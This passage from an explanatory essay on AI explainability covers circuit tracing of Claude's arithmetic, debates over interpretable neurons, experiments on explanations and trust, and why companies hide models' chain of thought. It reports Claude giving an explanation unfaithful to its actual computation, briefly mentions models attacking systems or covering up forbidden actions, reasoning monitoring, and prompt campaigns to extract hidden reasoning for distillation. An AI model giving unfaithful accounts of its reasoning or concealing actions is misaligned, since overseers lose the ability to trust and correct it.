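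Researchers who accept this explanation train a second network to untangle the first. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe the method that Anthropic used on Claude. The second network has to reproduce the output of the original neurons with units called features. It has a very large number of them but may use only a few at a time. Training makes the following total as small as possible:

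reproduction error + λ × penalty for active features.

The error is the sum of the squared differences between the original output and the copy, and λ sets how strongly training favours using few features. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers trained a network with 30 million features, of which an average of 235 were active at each token. They labelled a feature by reading texts in which it was active and finding what those texts had in common.

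They then substituted the features for the neurons to build a replacement model. Working backwards from its answer to a prompt, they calculated how much each feature had contributed to later ones. Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections, so a program removed the weakest. This typically cut the number of features and other contributors by a factor of ten while losing about 20% of the behaviour explained. Hundreds could still remain, with tens of thousands of connections, so the researchers grouped similar features by hand. Finally, they suppressed a group of features in the original model and checked whether the answer changed as the trace predicted.

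### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, considered two ways in which a model might answer a question like this: by working through intermediate steps, or by recalling an answer it had memorised. For 36 + 59, the trace showed a calculation, though an unfamiliar one:

1. Some features register the approximate size of each number, and others register its last digit.
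2. On one path, a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60 activates a feature for a sum near 92.
3. On another path, a feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to a number that ends in 9 activates a feature for a sum that ends in 5.
4. The two paths combine to produce 95.

Neither path gives the answer alone, but a rough estimate of 92 and a last digit of 5 are enough together, because 95 is the closest number to 92 that ends in 5. It is 3 away, and the next closest, 85, is 7 away. The four steps are a simplification, since Ameisen and colleagues also found a path of intermediate precision.

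The feature for 6 and 9 works like an entry in a memorised addition table, and there is a mathematical reason why the model needs something like it. A feature adds up what it receives from each number and becomes active if the total is high enough. Write f(a, b) for that total, measured from the point at which the feature becomes active. Because each number contributes separately,

f(1, 4) + f(2, 3) = f(1, 3) + f(2, 4).

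A single feature that detected every pair adding up to 5 would have to be active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, which makes both terms on the left positive. At least one term on the right must then be positive too, so the feature would also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, neither of which adds up to 5. The model therefore has to recognise particular combinations of digits before it can recognise a sum.

To test the trace, the researchers reversed the features for a number ending in 6, setting each to the negative of its usual value. Claude then answered 98. The tens digit stayed the same, and the last digit was 8, as it would be when adding 9 and 9. When they reversed the features for a number ending in 9, the answer should have been 92 by the same logic, since 6 plus 6 is 12, but Claude answered 91. The experiments support the idea that Claude computes the last digit on a separate path, but the researchers'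 account doesn't predict every answer.

The same table entry, the feature for adding 6 and 9, was also active in texts that contain no sums. In one reference to an article in the journal *Polymer*, the model had to predict the year of volume 36, which is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues swapped in the feature for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998. This is good evidence that the feature's label is correct, because nobody chose the label with journals in mind. The researchers could not explain how the model determines that a reference requires addition.

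### Claude's own account of the sum

When the researchers asked Claude how it got 95, it described the method taught in school of adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1, then adding the tens. They traced the answer in that conversation too and found the same features as before, with no sign that it had switched to carrying.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests why the model explains arithmetic differently from how it does it. The model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations that people had written, but it had to learn to do arithmetic without anything similar to imitate, and it developed a different procedure during training.

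In Felten's terms, Claude gave a justification, since carrying the 1 proves that 95 is correct. But it isn't a faithful explanation, because it doesn't describe how Claude got the answer. CK in Vienna could tell something was wrong because a very good score didn't fit a refusal. Claude's account fits its answer, so nobody could have found the fault without looking inside the model.

For a sum, this hardly matters. But if a lender asked a language model whether to grant a loan and then asked it for reasons, the reasons might resemble those that loan officers write, whatever had actually produced the recommendation. (Whether the reasoning that newer models write out before they answer is more faithful is a separate question.)

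### What the trace leaves out

The replacement model is an imperfect copy, with an error of 21.7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku on the researchers' measure. On a smaller test model, replacing neurons with features left the most likely next token unchanged only half the time, though Ameisen and colleagues had excluded the easiest predictions from this test. To make the copy match on a particular prompt, the researchers add correction terms for whatever the features miss, and nobody can interpret those terms. When someone asked for malicious software in jumbled spelling and Claude refused, nearly everything in the trace at the jumbled words was a correction term, so the researchers couldn't tell what had prompted the refusal.

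The method also takes the behaviour of the attention layers as given, so it follows information from one token to another without explaining why the model moved it. In one example, Claude had to choose the year the Second World War ended from three options. The trace showed that it answered B because a feature marked B as the correct option, but didn't show the more interesting step of how the model recognised 1945 as correct.

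Even when the copy gives the right output, it may compute it differently from the original model. Ameisen and colleagues changed features in both models and compared the effects, which were fairly similar one layer later but grew less similar over further layers.

Labels can also be wrong. The researchers first thought the feature for 6 and 9 represented any sum ending in 5, because a 5 tended to follow in the texts they had read. They found the mistake because they could test all 10,000 pairs of numbers from 0 to 99. Most of what a language model does cannot be tested this exhaustively, and they expected to do worse at labeling, say, dozens of slightly different features for refusing a request.

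Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples come from that quarter. Even in those cases, they captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. Tracing a prompt of a few dozen words took a few hours of human work, according to Anthropic. The Austrian energy supplier that refused a customer over his credit score received at least 6,000 applications a month. If a language model assessed them and a researcher spent three hours tracing each one, a month's applications would take 18,000 hours and might yield about 1,500 satisfying accounts. Although researchers had successfully traced one sum, the methods of early 2025 did not give companies a practical way to answer their customers.

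Outsiders can do this work only if they have the weights. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced free software for tracing popular models whose weights anyone can download. Claude's weights are not public. If a company keeps its weights secret and says its model is too complex to explain, outsiders cannot check that claim.

### Explanations that are hard to compute

Some limits on explanation would remain even if researchers had perfect labels for every part of a network. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló et al., 2020) examines how much computing it takes to find a sufficient reason, a set of facts about a case that determines the result whatever the other facts are.

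The lender with the three-line points table has a cutoff of 40. An applicant with an existing loan can score at most 25 (30 for a clean payment record and 20 for a steady job, minus 25 for the loan). The loan is therefore a sufficient reason for the refusal, and no reason can be shorter because it is a single fact.

Barceló and colleagues asked how hard it is to check a proposed reason, and how hard it is to find out whether a reason of a given length exists. They did this for models with yes-or-no inputs:

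| Model | Checking a proposed reason | Finding a smallest one |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum with a cut-off | Easy | Easy |
| Decision tree | Easy | Hard (NP-complete) |
| Neural network | Hard (co-NP-complete) | Harder still (Σ₂ᵖ-complete) |

"Easy" means that the time needed grows moderately as the model gets bigger. For a weighted sum, a program can rank the applicant's facts by how much changing each one could weaken the result, then test whether the top one is enough, then the top two, and so on. "Hard" means that every known method can take exponentially growing time in the worst case. Checking a reason in a neural network may require trying every combination of the remaining inputs, and 100 yes-or-no inputs have about 10³⁰ combinations. Finding the smallest reason is harder still, because a program has to search through possible reasons, and checking each one is already hard.

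Later work extended these results. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024) proved that it can be hard to check whether the same set of inputs is sufficient for every possible applicant, even when the model is only a weighted sum. *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (2025) found that the smallest reasons in neural networks are still hard to identify under less demanding requirements, such as a reason having to hold only for slight changes to the other inputs. It proposes training a network to give a concise reason with each prediction.

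These are proofs, so better software will not overturn them, but they cover only the worst case and the search for the smallest reason. A decision tree with ten questions poses no difficulty in practice. For a tree of any size, a program can start with all the facts about an applicant and drop them one at a time, putting a fact back if the rest no longer settle the result. The facts that remain form a reason with nothing superfluous in it. A different, shorter reason may exist, but most applicants would be content with this one.

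This kind of hardness also doesn't match what people find hard to follow. A decision tree is one of the easiest models to read, yet the table lists finding its smallest reasons as hard. In the addition study, a sufficient reason for the answer 95 is easy to state. The prompt asked for 36 plus 59, and changing either number alone would change the sum. But that reason doesn't describe the two paths inside the model. The proofs limit one useful form of explanation, but they don't show that tracing a calculation must fail.

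### The dispute over neurons in 2026

Anthropic needed a replacement model because its researchers thought neurons were too tangled to read, and in their tests neurons did worse than features. By the end of 2026 several groups were disputing this. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that descriptions based on neurons can be as compact as those based on learned features, and traced calculations directly through the neurons.

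In October, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire went further. He argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers, including himself, had misread the classic evidence for superposition. For example, he now thinks the neuron for cats and cars responds to a V shape they share, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. He also retrained the old image network with a more modern design but the same size and training data. At least 99% of the neurons in the new version's last layer were easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original's.

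Cammarata thinks that most neurons that seem to do unrelated jobs started with one job and then took on related ones. One neuron in a language model began by detecting the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy" and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". He estimates that about 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, if positive and negative activations count separately, and that another 7% have two related jobs. He does not yet understand 2% to 4%. In 2023, a project he started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons in an earlier model interpretable.

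Cammarata himself says that the 90% estimate depends on what counts as one job. A neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, which a strict reader might count as separate jobs. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, his colleagues Tigges, Kowal and others (2026) ran tests that depend less on judgement. They had AI agents write a description of each neuron they studied in a newer Qwen model, then asked another model to predict from the description whether the neuron would fire on a passage. The predictions were right 95% of the time, but the task was fairly easy because the comparison was with random text. In a harder test, they switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activations with values predicted from the description. This repaired 73% of the repairable damage. They also report that some neurons have unrelated jobs.

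Shone and Dunlap (2026), two researchers at Anthropic, reached a similar conclusion in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* by looking at what neurons add to a model's output. They describe a neuron that promotes the word "John" both when the model has to name the writer of the fourth Gospel and when it has to name John the Ripper, a password-cracking program. The two subjects are unrelated, but the neuron does the same thing in both. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually takes changes to many neurons, though most of those neurons represent something related to the fact.

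A language model can be hard to follow even if each of its neurons is readable. Tigges and colleagues found that switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations at each step increased the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply on the forum LessWrong, measures how many neurons 23 models of different sizes need to stay within the same increase in error. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons that had to stay on fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but their number rose about twentyfold. Even someone who could read every one of those neurons would have about twenty times as many to keep in mind for each token the largest model produces as for each token from the smallest.

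Other researchers doubted that much had changed. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that less than 0.01% of the best models' inner workings are understood. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% can both be roughly right, because a researcher may know what most of the parts respond to without being able to say how they work together to write a legal argument.

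### Too complex for now, or for good

Nobody can follow the whole calculation of a large language model. But the complexity argument also assumes that any account short enough to follow will be inaccurate, and the addition study is a counterexample. Its four-step account leaves out nearly everything that goes on in Claude while it adds, but it describes real parts of the calculation, and interfering with those parts changed the answer in mostly predictable ways.

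The main obstacles in that study came from the method. Its features missed part of the calculation, it didn't explain the attention layers, and people had to sort the results by hand. Researchers have since found ways to work without a replacement model, and AI agents now write descriptions that people used to write. This progress may not keep up with models that use more neurons at every step, but a company can't treat the limits of 2025 as permanent.

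Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's interpretability team once focused on fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks but now gives priority to work that could improve safety immediately or within 18 months. Jack Lindsey, who was also the first author of the addition study, says the priorities changed because models have misbehaved in ways that need investigating now and newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. He doesn't say that full understanding is impossible.

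The team now asks narrower questions, such as what a model was responding to when it attacked a computer system or tried to cover up something it wasn't allowed to do. A partial account can be enough to answer these. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that single neurons, chosen for what they respond to, generally detect harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than a classifier trained for the purpose. The neurons also helped an auditor find behaviour that someone had deliberately hidden in a model.

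A borrower who is refused a loan also has a narrow question. If a language model rejected her application, the lender could still answer Felten's what-if questions by running the model again, without understanding its neurons. It would be harder for her to find out whether the model had inferred her nationality from her name and counted it against her. Changing the name would be a first test, but the model might also infer her nationality from her address or the way she writes, and an investigator might have to examine the model's internal workings to be sure.

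## Experiments on whether understanding a model makes people trust it

Even if researchers could trace everything a language model does, organisations could still argue that explaining a system does not make people trust it more. The complaints about SCHUFA's published points could not settle whether this is true. To measure the average effect of explanations on trust, researchers have to give them to some people at random and withhold them from others.

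### Trust, reliance and warranted trust

Trust is an attitude that researchers usually measure with a questionnaire, while reliance is behaviour that they measure by counting how often people follow a system's advice. Someone can say she trusts a navigation app and still take her own route, or distrust it and follow it because she is lost.

How much trust is warranted also depends on the system. Suppose a program gives a loan officer the right advice on 80 of 100 applications. If she always follows it, she makes 20 mistakes. If an explanation helps her catch ten of the program's errors, she follows the program's advice 90 times and makes ten mistakes. An experiment that only counted how often she followed the program would show her reliance falling by a tenth, which would make the explanation look like a failure.

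In her TEDx talk *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill says she thinks people should aim to trust those who are trustworthy and no one else. She rejects the common view that society needs more trust. People who gave their savings to the fraudster Bernard Madoff, for example, trusted too much.

### Pricing apartments with a model

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four online experiments in which 3,800 participants estimated the selling prices of New York apartments. Everyone saw eight facts about each apartment, such as its floor area, number of bathrooms and distance from the subway. Most also got help from a model that calculated a price as a weighted sum.

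One version of the model used only floor area and bathrooms, and another used all eight facts. Some participants saw a clear model, which displayed its weights, and others saw an opaque model, which displayed only the price. The two versions gave the same price after rounding on all but one of the test apartments, so the groups received the same advice and differed only in what they knew about where it came from.

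In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments and learned the real price of each. For twelve new apartments, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then estimated the price themselves. Those with the clear two-input model were best at guessing its predictions. They only had to add $1,000 per square foot and $350,000 per bathroom, then adjust by a fixed amount. Those with the clear eight-input model were worst, so seeing all the weights did not help when there were many of them.

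But people who understood the simple model better did not follow it more. On ordinary apartments, they deviated from their model's estimates about as much as people with the opaque eight-input model did. They reported slightly more confidence in it, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but this difference was not significant when the researchers repeated the experiment. People who had a model were more accurate than people without one, but would have been even more accurate if they had copied its answers.

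The last two apartments tested whether people noticed large mistakes. One had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, however few bedrooms there were, so its price was far too high. Participants who could see the weights corrected this price less than those who could not, even though the weights showed the cause of the error. For the other apartment, which had one bedroom and two bathrooms, the groups stayed about equally close to the model's price.

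Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the numbers on the screen had distracted people from the odd layout. People with a clear model could also work out its inflated price, and may then have stuck to that figure. The later experiments support this account:

- In the second, 750 people saw prices closer to the American average, and the results were much the same.
- In the third, 1,000 people estimated every price before they met the model. Seeing the weights no longer made them worse at correcting its mistakes.
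- In the fourth, 800 people used the two-input model, and half of them got a warning when an apartment had an unusual layout. Without the warning, seeing the weights again made people worse at correcting the price. With it, the difference was no longer significant.

The third experiment also measured how far people moved towards the model's advice. If someone first guesses u₁, the model says m and the person's final answer is u₂, then

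weight of advice = |u₂ − u₁| / |m − u₁|.

Someone who guesses $800,000, gets a prediction of $1.2 million from the model and settles on $1 million has moved halfway toward it, which is a weight of 0.5. The weight did not differ significantly between the clear two-input model and the opaque eight-input one. Labelling the opaque advice as coming from a human expert rather than a model also made no significant difference.

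These results support the trust argument's claim that explanations do not increase reliance. They are weaker evidence for hiding a model, because a one-line warning was enough to undo the harm from showing the weights. The researchers themselves used the weights to see that the model overvalued bathrooms, and designed the three-bathroom apartment to exploit this. Seeing the weights may therefore help people looking for a model's faults, even if it does not help participants paid $2.50 to price a series of apartments.

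Seeing the model's weights may have added little to what participants learned in the practice round. They had already compared the model's prices with ten real ones, which is good evidence of how reliable it is. Someone who is refused a loan has no such record of the model's accuracy.

### Students who got a lower grade than they expected

Unlike the people pricing apartments, the 103 participants in *How Much Information?* (Kizilcec, 2016) had a personal stake in the result, because they were students in an online course whose own essays were being graded. Each student graded some classmates' essays as well as their own. A program then combined the classmates' marks and corrected for markers who were harsh, lenient or inaccurate.

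Kizilcec randomly assigned students to one of three versions of the results page. The students then rated how well they understood the grading, how fair and accurate it was, and how much they trusted their classmates to grade fairly. Kizilcec averaged the answers into a trust score from 0 to 6. Students counted as disappointed if their grade was more than two points below the one they had given themselves.

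| What the page showed | Trust among disappointed students | Trust among other students |
|---|---|---|
| Grade only | 3.02 | 4.18 |
| Grade and a description of the correction | 3.72 | 3.70 |
| Grade, description, raw marks and adjustments | 2.77 | 3.89 |

Students disappointed with their grade trusted the grading more if they read how it worked, but not if they also saw the marks behind their grade. Kizilcec offers two possible reasons: the extra figures may have confused them, or may have drawn their attention back to the bad result. A third possibility is that some students had good reason to lose trust, as a student would if she discovered that one classmate gave her essay nine points and another gave it three.

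The rise in trust is also less reassuring than it looks, because a similar description of a bad procedure might have raised trust just as much. The description students read included "an expectation maximization algorithm with a prior for class grades", which few of them could have checked, and a statement that the procedure corrected for bias.

The experiment was small, with 30 to 39 students for each version of the page, and only some of them were disappointed. But it suggests a reason why other studies disagree. If explanations mainly affect people who got a bad result, an experiment in which most people are content could easily miss the effect.

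*Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) combined 90 studies published between 2017 and 2024, mostly of systems other than generative AI. It found a correlation of about 0.20 (95% confidence interval 0.17 to 0.22) between how explainable a system was and how much people trusted it. The link is positive but weak, since differences in explainability account for only about 4% of the variation in trust (0.20 squared).

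People may also trust a system for other reasons. Atf and Lewis describe a project in Vienna in which residents helped design a tool that calculated their carbon footprints. The residents appreciated the details of the calculation but were not much swayed by them. They trusted the tool largely because it was made by researchers rather than a profit-seeking company.

### Following right and wrong advice

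In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal and colleagues (2020) tested whether people trust an AI at the right moments, which a questionnaire cannot show. They counted how often participants accepted good and bad advice from the AI while judging whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answering logic questions from a law school admission test. The AI was about as accurate as an unaided person, so each had a chance to correct the other.

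Some participants saw the AI's answer and its confidence, while others also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation highlighted the words that had most influenced the answer. For the logic questions, it was a short argument written by one of the researchers. People who judged 50 reviews earned a bonus for getting more than 90% right, which they could not do by copying an AI that was right 84% of the time.

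On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time. Seeing the AI's answer and its confidence raised this to 89%, and adding an explanation made effectively no difference (88%). Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong, so the benefit and harm roughly cancelled out. The same happened with the logic questions. On the book reviews, however, people who saw an explanation did about 5% better on the AI's mistakes than people who saw only its confidence, perhaps because most people could see for themselves when the AI was wrong.

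Bansal and colleagues tried to improve the explanations. When the AI was unsure, it also highlighted the words that pointed to the opposite answer. People agreed with the AI less in those cases, but their overall accuracy did not significantly improve. Replacing the AI's highlights with a person's didn't significantly improve accuracy either, though more people said the assistance was useful.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) found the same pattern when it combined 370 results from 106 experiments. It compared them using Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical variation in scores. By convention, a value of about 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

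People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). Explanations from the AI made no significant difference to the second result (g = −0.25 with an explanation and −0.21 without).

It did matter whether people were better at the task than the AI. In one set of experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues discuss, people identified 81% of birds correctly and the AI 73%, but together they reached 90%. On fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time and the AI 73%, and together they reached 69%, which was worse than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when the AI is wrong. If so, knowing the subject may help people judge when to trust the AI more than understanding the model does.

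### Explanations written by language models

Most people are now more familiar with the paragraphs that chatbots write to support their answers than with highlighted words and weights. These paragraphs are usually justifications in Felten's sense, like Claude's account of carrying the 1.

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested these paragraphs on 308 American adults. They chose factual questions that most people get wrong, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, and had ChatGPT argue for both the right and the wrong answer to each. Participants saw one of the answers, with or without its argument and with or without links to three sources. The last two columns below are calculated from the results. They show how many questions people would get right with a model of a given accuracy if they treated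 its answers the same way.

| What came with the answer | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong | People's accuracy if model is 50% accurate | People's accuracy if model is 90% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% | 62.7% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% | 72.1% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% | 69.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% | 74.2% |

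As in the earlier experiments, explanations made people agree more with the model's answers, both right and wrong. If the model were very accurate, this would make people more accurate too, because they would seldom be agreeing with a wrong answer, but they would be no better at recognising a mistake.

When answers came without an explanation, adding sources raised people's agreement with right answers by about six percentage points and lowered their agreement with wrong ones by ten. People clicked on the sources only about a quarter of the time, but 45 participants wrote that they had rejected an answer because it conflicted with them.

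People also noticed when an explanation contradicted itself. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but its population figures, 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, put the share at about half. Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contained such contradictions, and people relied on them less than on the consistent ones. Explanations can therefore help people catch mistakes in a way that an answer alone can't. This will become less useful if models learn to argue for wrong answers more consistently.

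Explanations also reduced people's interest in asking follow-up questions. When a wrong answer came without an explanation or sources, 65% said they were likely to ask one, compared with 28% when it came with an explanation. Explanations also raised people's confidence in their own final answers by about half a point on a seven-point scale.

*Show me the evidence* (2026) reports that, among people who used AI to check facts, those who reported more trust in the AI on a questionnaire made slightly more use of its explanations (a correlation of 0.26) and slightly less use of the underlying evidence (−0.29). One participant wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". These correlations do not show whether explanations made people more trusting or trusting people preferred explanations. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports the same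 correlation of 0.26 but treats the questionnaire answers as a measure of "subjective reliance" rather than trust.

In October 2026, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone published a much larger review in *AutoAnalysis*, using AI agents to find and combine 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI. As before, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35). This time, AI improved people's performance more, compared with working alone, when it gave an explanation (p = 0.002).

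Vaccaro and colleagues warn that this comparison is exploratory. They tested several factors without correcting for the number of tests, and experiments with explanations may differ from the others in many ways. But the finding fits the table above. If the AI is usually better than the person, anything that makes people agree with it more will tend to improve their results, whether or not it helps them judge when to agree.

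### What people say they want

Experiments on reliance do not show whether people would rather have an explanation or a more accurate system. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) describes two British citizens' juries that considered this choice in February 2019. The 18 members of each jury were chosen to resemble the population of England and spent five days questioning experts and discussing the issue.

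The jurors could choose a system that explained itself fully but was less accurate than a human expert, one that matched an expert and explained itself partly, or one that beat the experts and explained nothing. They voted on four uses:

| Use | Full explanation, least accurate | Partial explanation | No explanation, most accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing strokes | 0% | 14% | 86% |
| Matching donated kidneys to patients | 3% | 6% | 92% |
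| Selecting job applicants | 19% | 56% | 25% |
| Criminal justice | 42% | 36% | 22% |

In medicine, the jurors overwhelmingly preferred accuracy. In hiring, most chose the compromise, largely because 14 of the 18 Coventry jurors voted for it. The Manchester jury split evenly among the three systems. In criminal justice, full explanation got the most votes but not a majority.

Jurors who favoured explanation said that it helps people learn how to do better next time and helps others find bias. Someone who is turned down for a job can use advice on how to improve, but a patient who needs urgent stroke treatment has little use for it. One group compared the kidney decision to winning the lottery, where you only need to know that you won, though a patient who was passed over might disagree.

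In *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence*, Nussberger, Luo and colleagues (2022) put similar questions to 2,475 people in seven studies. When accuracy was not at issue, representative samples in the United States and Britain rated the importance of explanations at about 3.7 out of 5 on average across some twenty uses of AI. People cared more about explanations when the stakes were high or when the AI was allocating something scarce.

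But when people had to choose between accuracy and explainability, they preferred accuracy, and the preference was slightly stronger for high stakes and scarce resources. This seems to conflict with the juries' votes on criminal justice, but the questions differed. Nussberger and colleagues asked people to choose a point between a completely accurate AI that explained nothing and a completely explainable one that was "not at all accurate". Hardly anyone would want the second, however much they valued explanations. They also asked about vaccines, emergency aid, insurance, hiring and airline seats, but not about criminal justice.

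In both studies, people had to give up accuracy to get an explanation, which real systems do not always require. The juries were most willing to give up accuracy in criminal justice, but simple rules had already matched the accuracy of COMPAS in Florida, and a juror who knew that might not have had to choose between accuracy and an explanation.

### Contesting a decision without trusting the system

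Van der Veer and colleagues mention that, besides building trust, explanations can let people verify a decision and contest it. On the trust argument, an explanation is only worth giving if it produces trust, which leaves out this purpose. When a court publishes its reasons, the losing side can use them to appeal, so they are useful even if that side still thinks the judges were wrong.

The refused applicant in Finland had good reason to trust the lender less once he learned how its credit score worked, but learning this also helped get the practice banned. The lender can owe him reasons for its decision even if most other applicants would ignore theirs.

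An explanation can also stop an organisation from using its software as an excuse. Nussberger and colleagues describe a case in which administrators got Covid-19 vaccines before frontline health workers. Officials blamed a "very complex algorithm", but it was a fairly simple formula that people had written by hand. Anyone who had seen the formula could have challenged both the ranking and the officials' excuse.

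The experiments raise a difficulty for this reply. If people who read a fluent explanation ask fewer questions and accept more wrong answers, a company could use explanations to discourage complaints. A refused applicant may be less likely to appeal after reading a persuasive paragraph than after receiving no explanation. An explanation meant to help someone contest a decision therefore has to include something the person can check, such as the facts the system used about them. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, people could compare the sources with the answer.

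People can also check facts about themselves more easily than facts about strangers' apartments. Glenn Rodríguez recognised the wrong answer on his COMPAS form because he knew his own prison record. Most participants in these experiments used advice on questions that did not affect them, so the results apply more to a loan officer using a model than to an applicant who is refused a loan. To learn whether explanations help applicants, researchers could put errors into some practice refusals, vary the explanation, and count how many people find the error and appeal.

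## Why AI companies hide their models' reasoning

Before answering a hard question, a language model can work through the problem in text, sometimes for thousands of words. This text, which researchers call a chain of thought, looks like an ideal explanation because readers can follow the attempt line by line. When OpenAI released its o1 model in September 2024, it hid the chain of thought from users and showed them a model-written summary instead.

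*Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) explains why OpenAI hides its model's reasoning from users. One reason was competitive advantage, which is the trade secret argument. Another was that OpenAI might want to monitor the reasoning, for instance for signs that the model was manipulating a user. Monitoring requires unaltered text, so OpenAI could not train the model to follow company policy in its reasoning, and it did not want users to see text without that training. This resembles the gaming argument, except that the model, rather than the people it judges, would adapt. OpenAI acknowledged that monitoring assumes the reasoning is "faithful and legible". If it is not, complexity and trust are also reasons to hide it.

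### What users see instead

The software developer Simon Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, called it frustrating that customers pay for reasoning they can't see. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares how much reasoning OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made available, according to their documentation in May 2026. OpenAI still returned only summaries and a count of the hidden tokens. Google displayed the thinking process beside the answer in Agent Studio, its console for developers. Anthropic had settings for the full text and for a summary, but its Fable and Mythos models omitted the reasoning by default.

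A summary can omit information that a user needs. Suppose a model assessing a loan application writes in its reasoning that two debts in the file might be the same debt, then counts both. The summary might mention only that the applicant owes too much. She could have corrected the mistake quickly, but she has no way of knowing about it. The company chooses how to summarise, much as a credit bureau can choose which counterfactual to send.

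### Copying a model from its explanations

With a simple model, it is possible to calculate how much an explanation gives away. The lender that refused Daniel gave one point for every thousand dollars of income and five for every year of credit history. A rival that knows the score is a weighted sum, but not the weights, can write it as

f(x₁, x₂) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b,

where x₁ is income in thousands, x₂ is years of history and b is a fixed number of points. There are three unknowns, so three scores are enough. If the rival submits applications with (40, 2), (41, 2) and (40, 3), it gets back 50, 51 and 55. The second score shows that w₁ is 1, the third shows that w₂ is 5, and b must then be 0. In general, a rival can copy a linear model with d inputs from d + 1 predictions, as long as no application merely repeats what the others reveal.

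If the lender explains each score by showing its gradient, which is how much the score would change for a small increase in each input, the rival can work out the whole model from one application. In a linear model the gradient is the list of weights, here (1, 5), so the rival only has to calculate b = 50 − (1 × 40) − (5 × 2) = 0. For a linear model with the 23 inputs in FICO's data, the explanation would cut the number of applications needed from 24 to one.

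Milli and co-authors generalised this in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (2019). They proved that someone who can request gradients can copy a neural network that has one intermediate layer, and that the number of requests needed doesn't grow with the number of inputs the network takes. In their experiments, copying from gradients took far fewer requests than copying from predictions alone.

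A single counterfactual, like the one the CJEU suggested for CK, reveals much less than a full set of weights. But the more precisely an explanation describes a model, the more it helps competitors.

Nobody can solve for the billions of weights in a language model this way, so competitors use distillation, training one model to imitate another's outputs. The answer to a mathematics problem may be a single number, while the reasoning behind it gives the imitating model thousands of words to learn from. In *s1* (2025), Muennighoff and colleagues trained an open model on only 1,000 questions together with a Google model's reasoning, and its score on a hard mathematics contest rose from about 27% to 50%.

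In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic said DeepSeek had, in some requests, asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. The same month, Google reported a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts meant to make Gemini reveal its full reasoning, and OpenAI complained to a US House committee that DeepSeek was training on the outputs of OpenAI's models.

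These companies have a commercial interest in making the accusations, but the danger they describe is real. The second premise of the trade secret argument, that an explanation would let competitors copy the system, is much more plausible here than it was for credit scores. SCHUFA could publish its points because competitors would still lack its records, but reasoning text is itself what competitors want.

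A competitor can also get good training material from reasoning that misdescribes what happened inside the model, as long as it reliably leads to right answers. Raw reasoning can therefore be more useful to a competitor than to a user who wants to know why she got a particular answer.

Hiding a model's reasoning gives a company only partial protection, since a competitor can still train on the model's answers or, as DeepSeek allegedly did, ask it for new explanations. A competitor also needs at least hundreds of examples, so a company could release the reasoning behind a single contested decision, such as a refused loan, without giving competitors much.

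### Secrecy about training data

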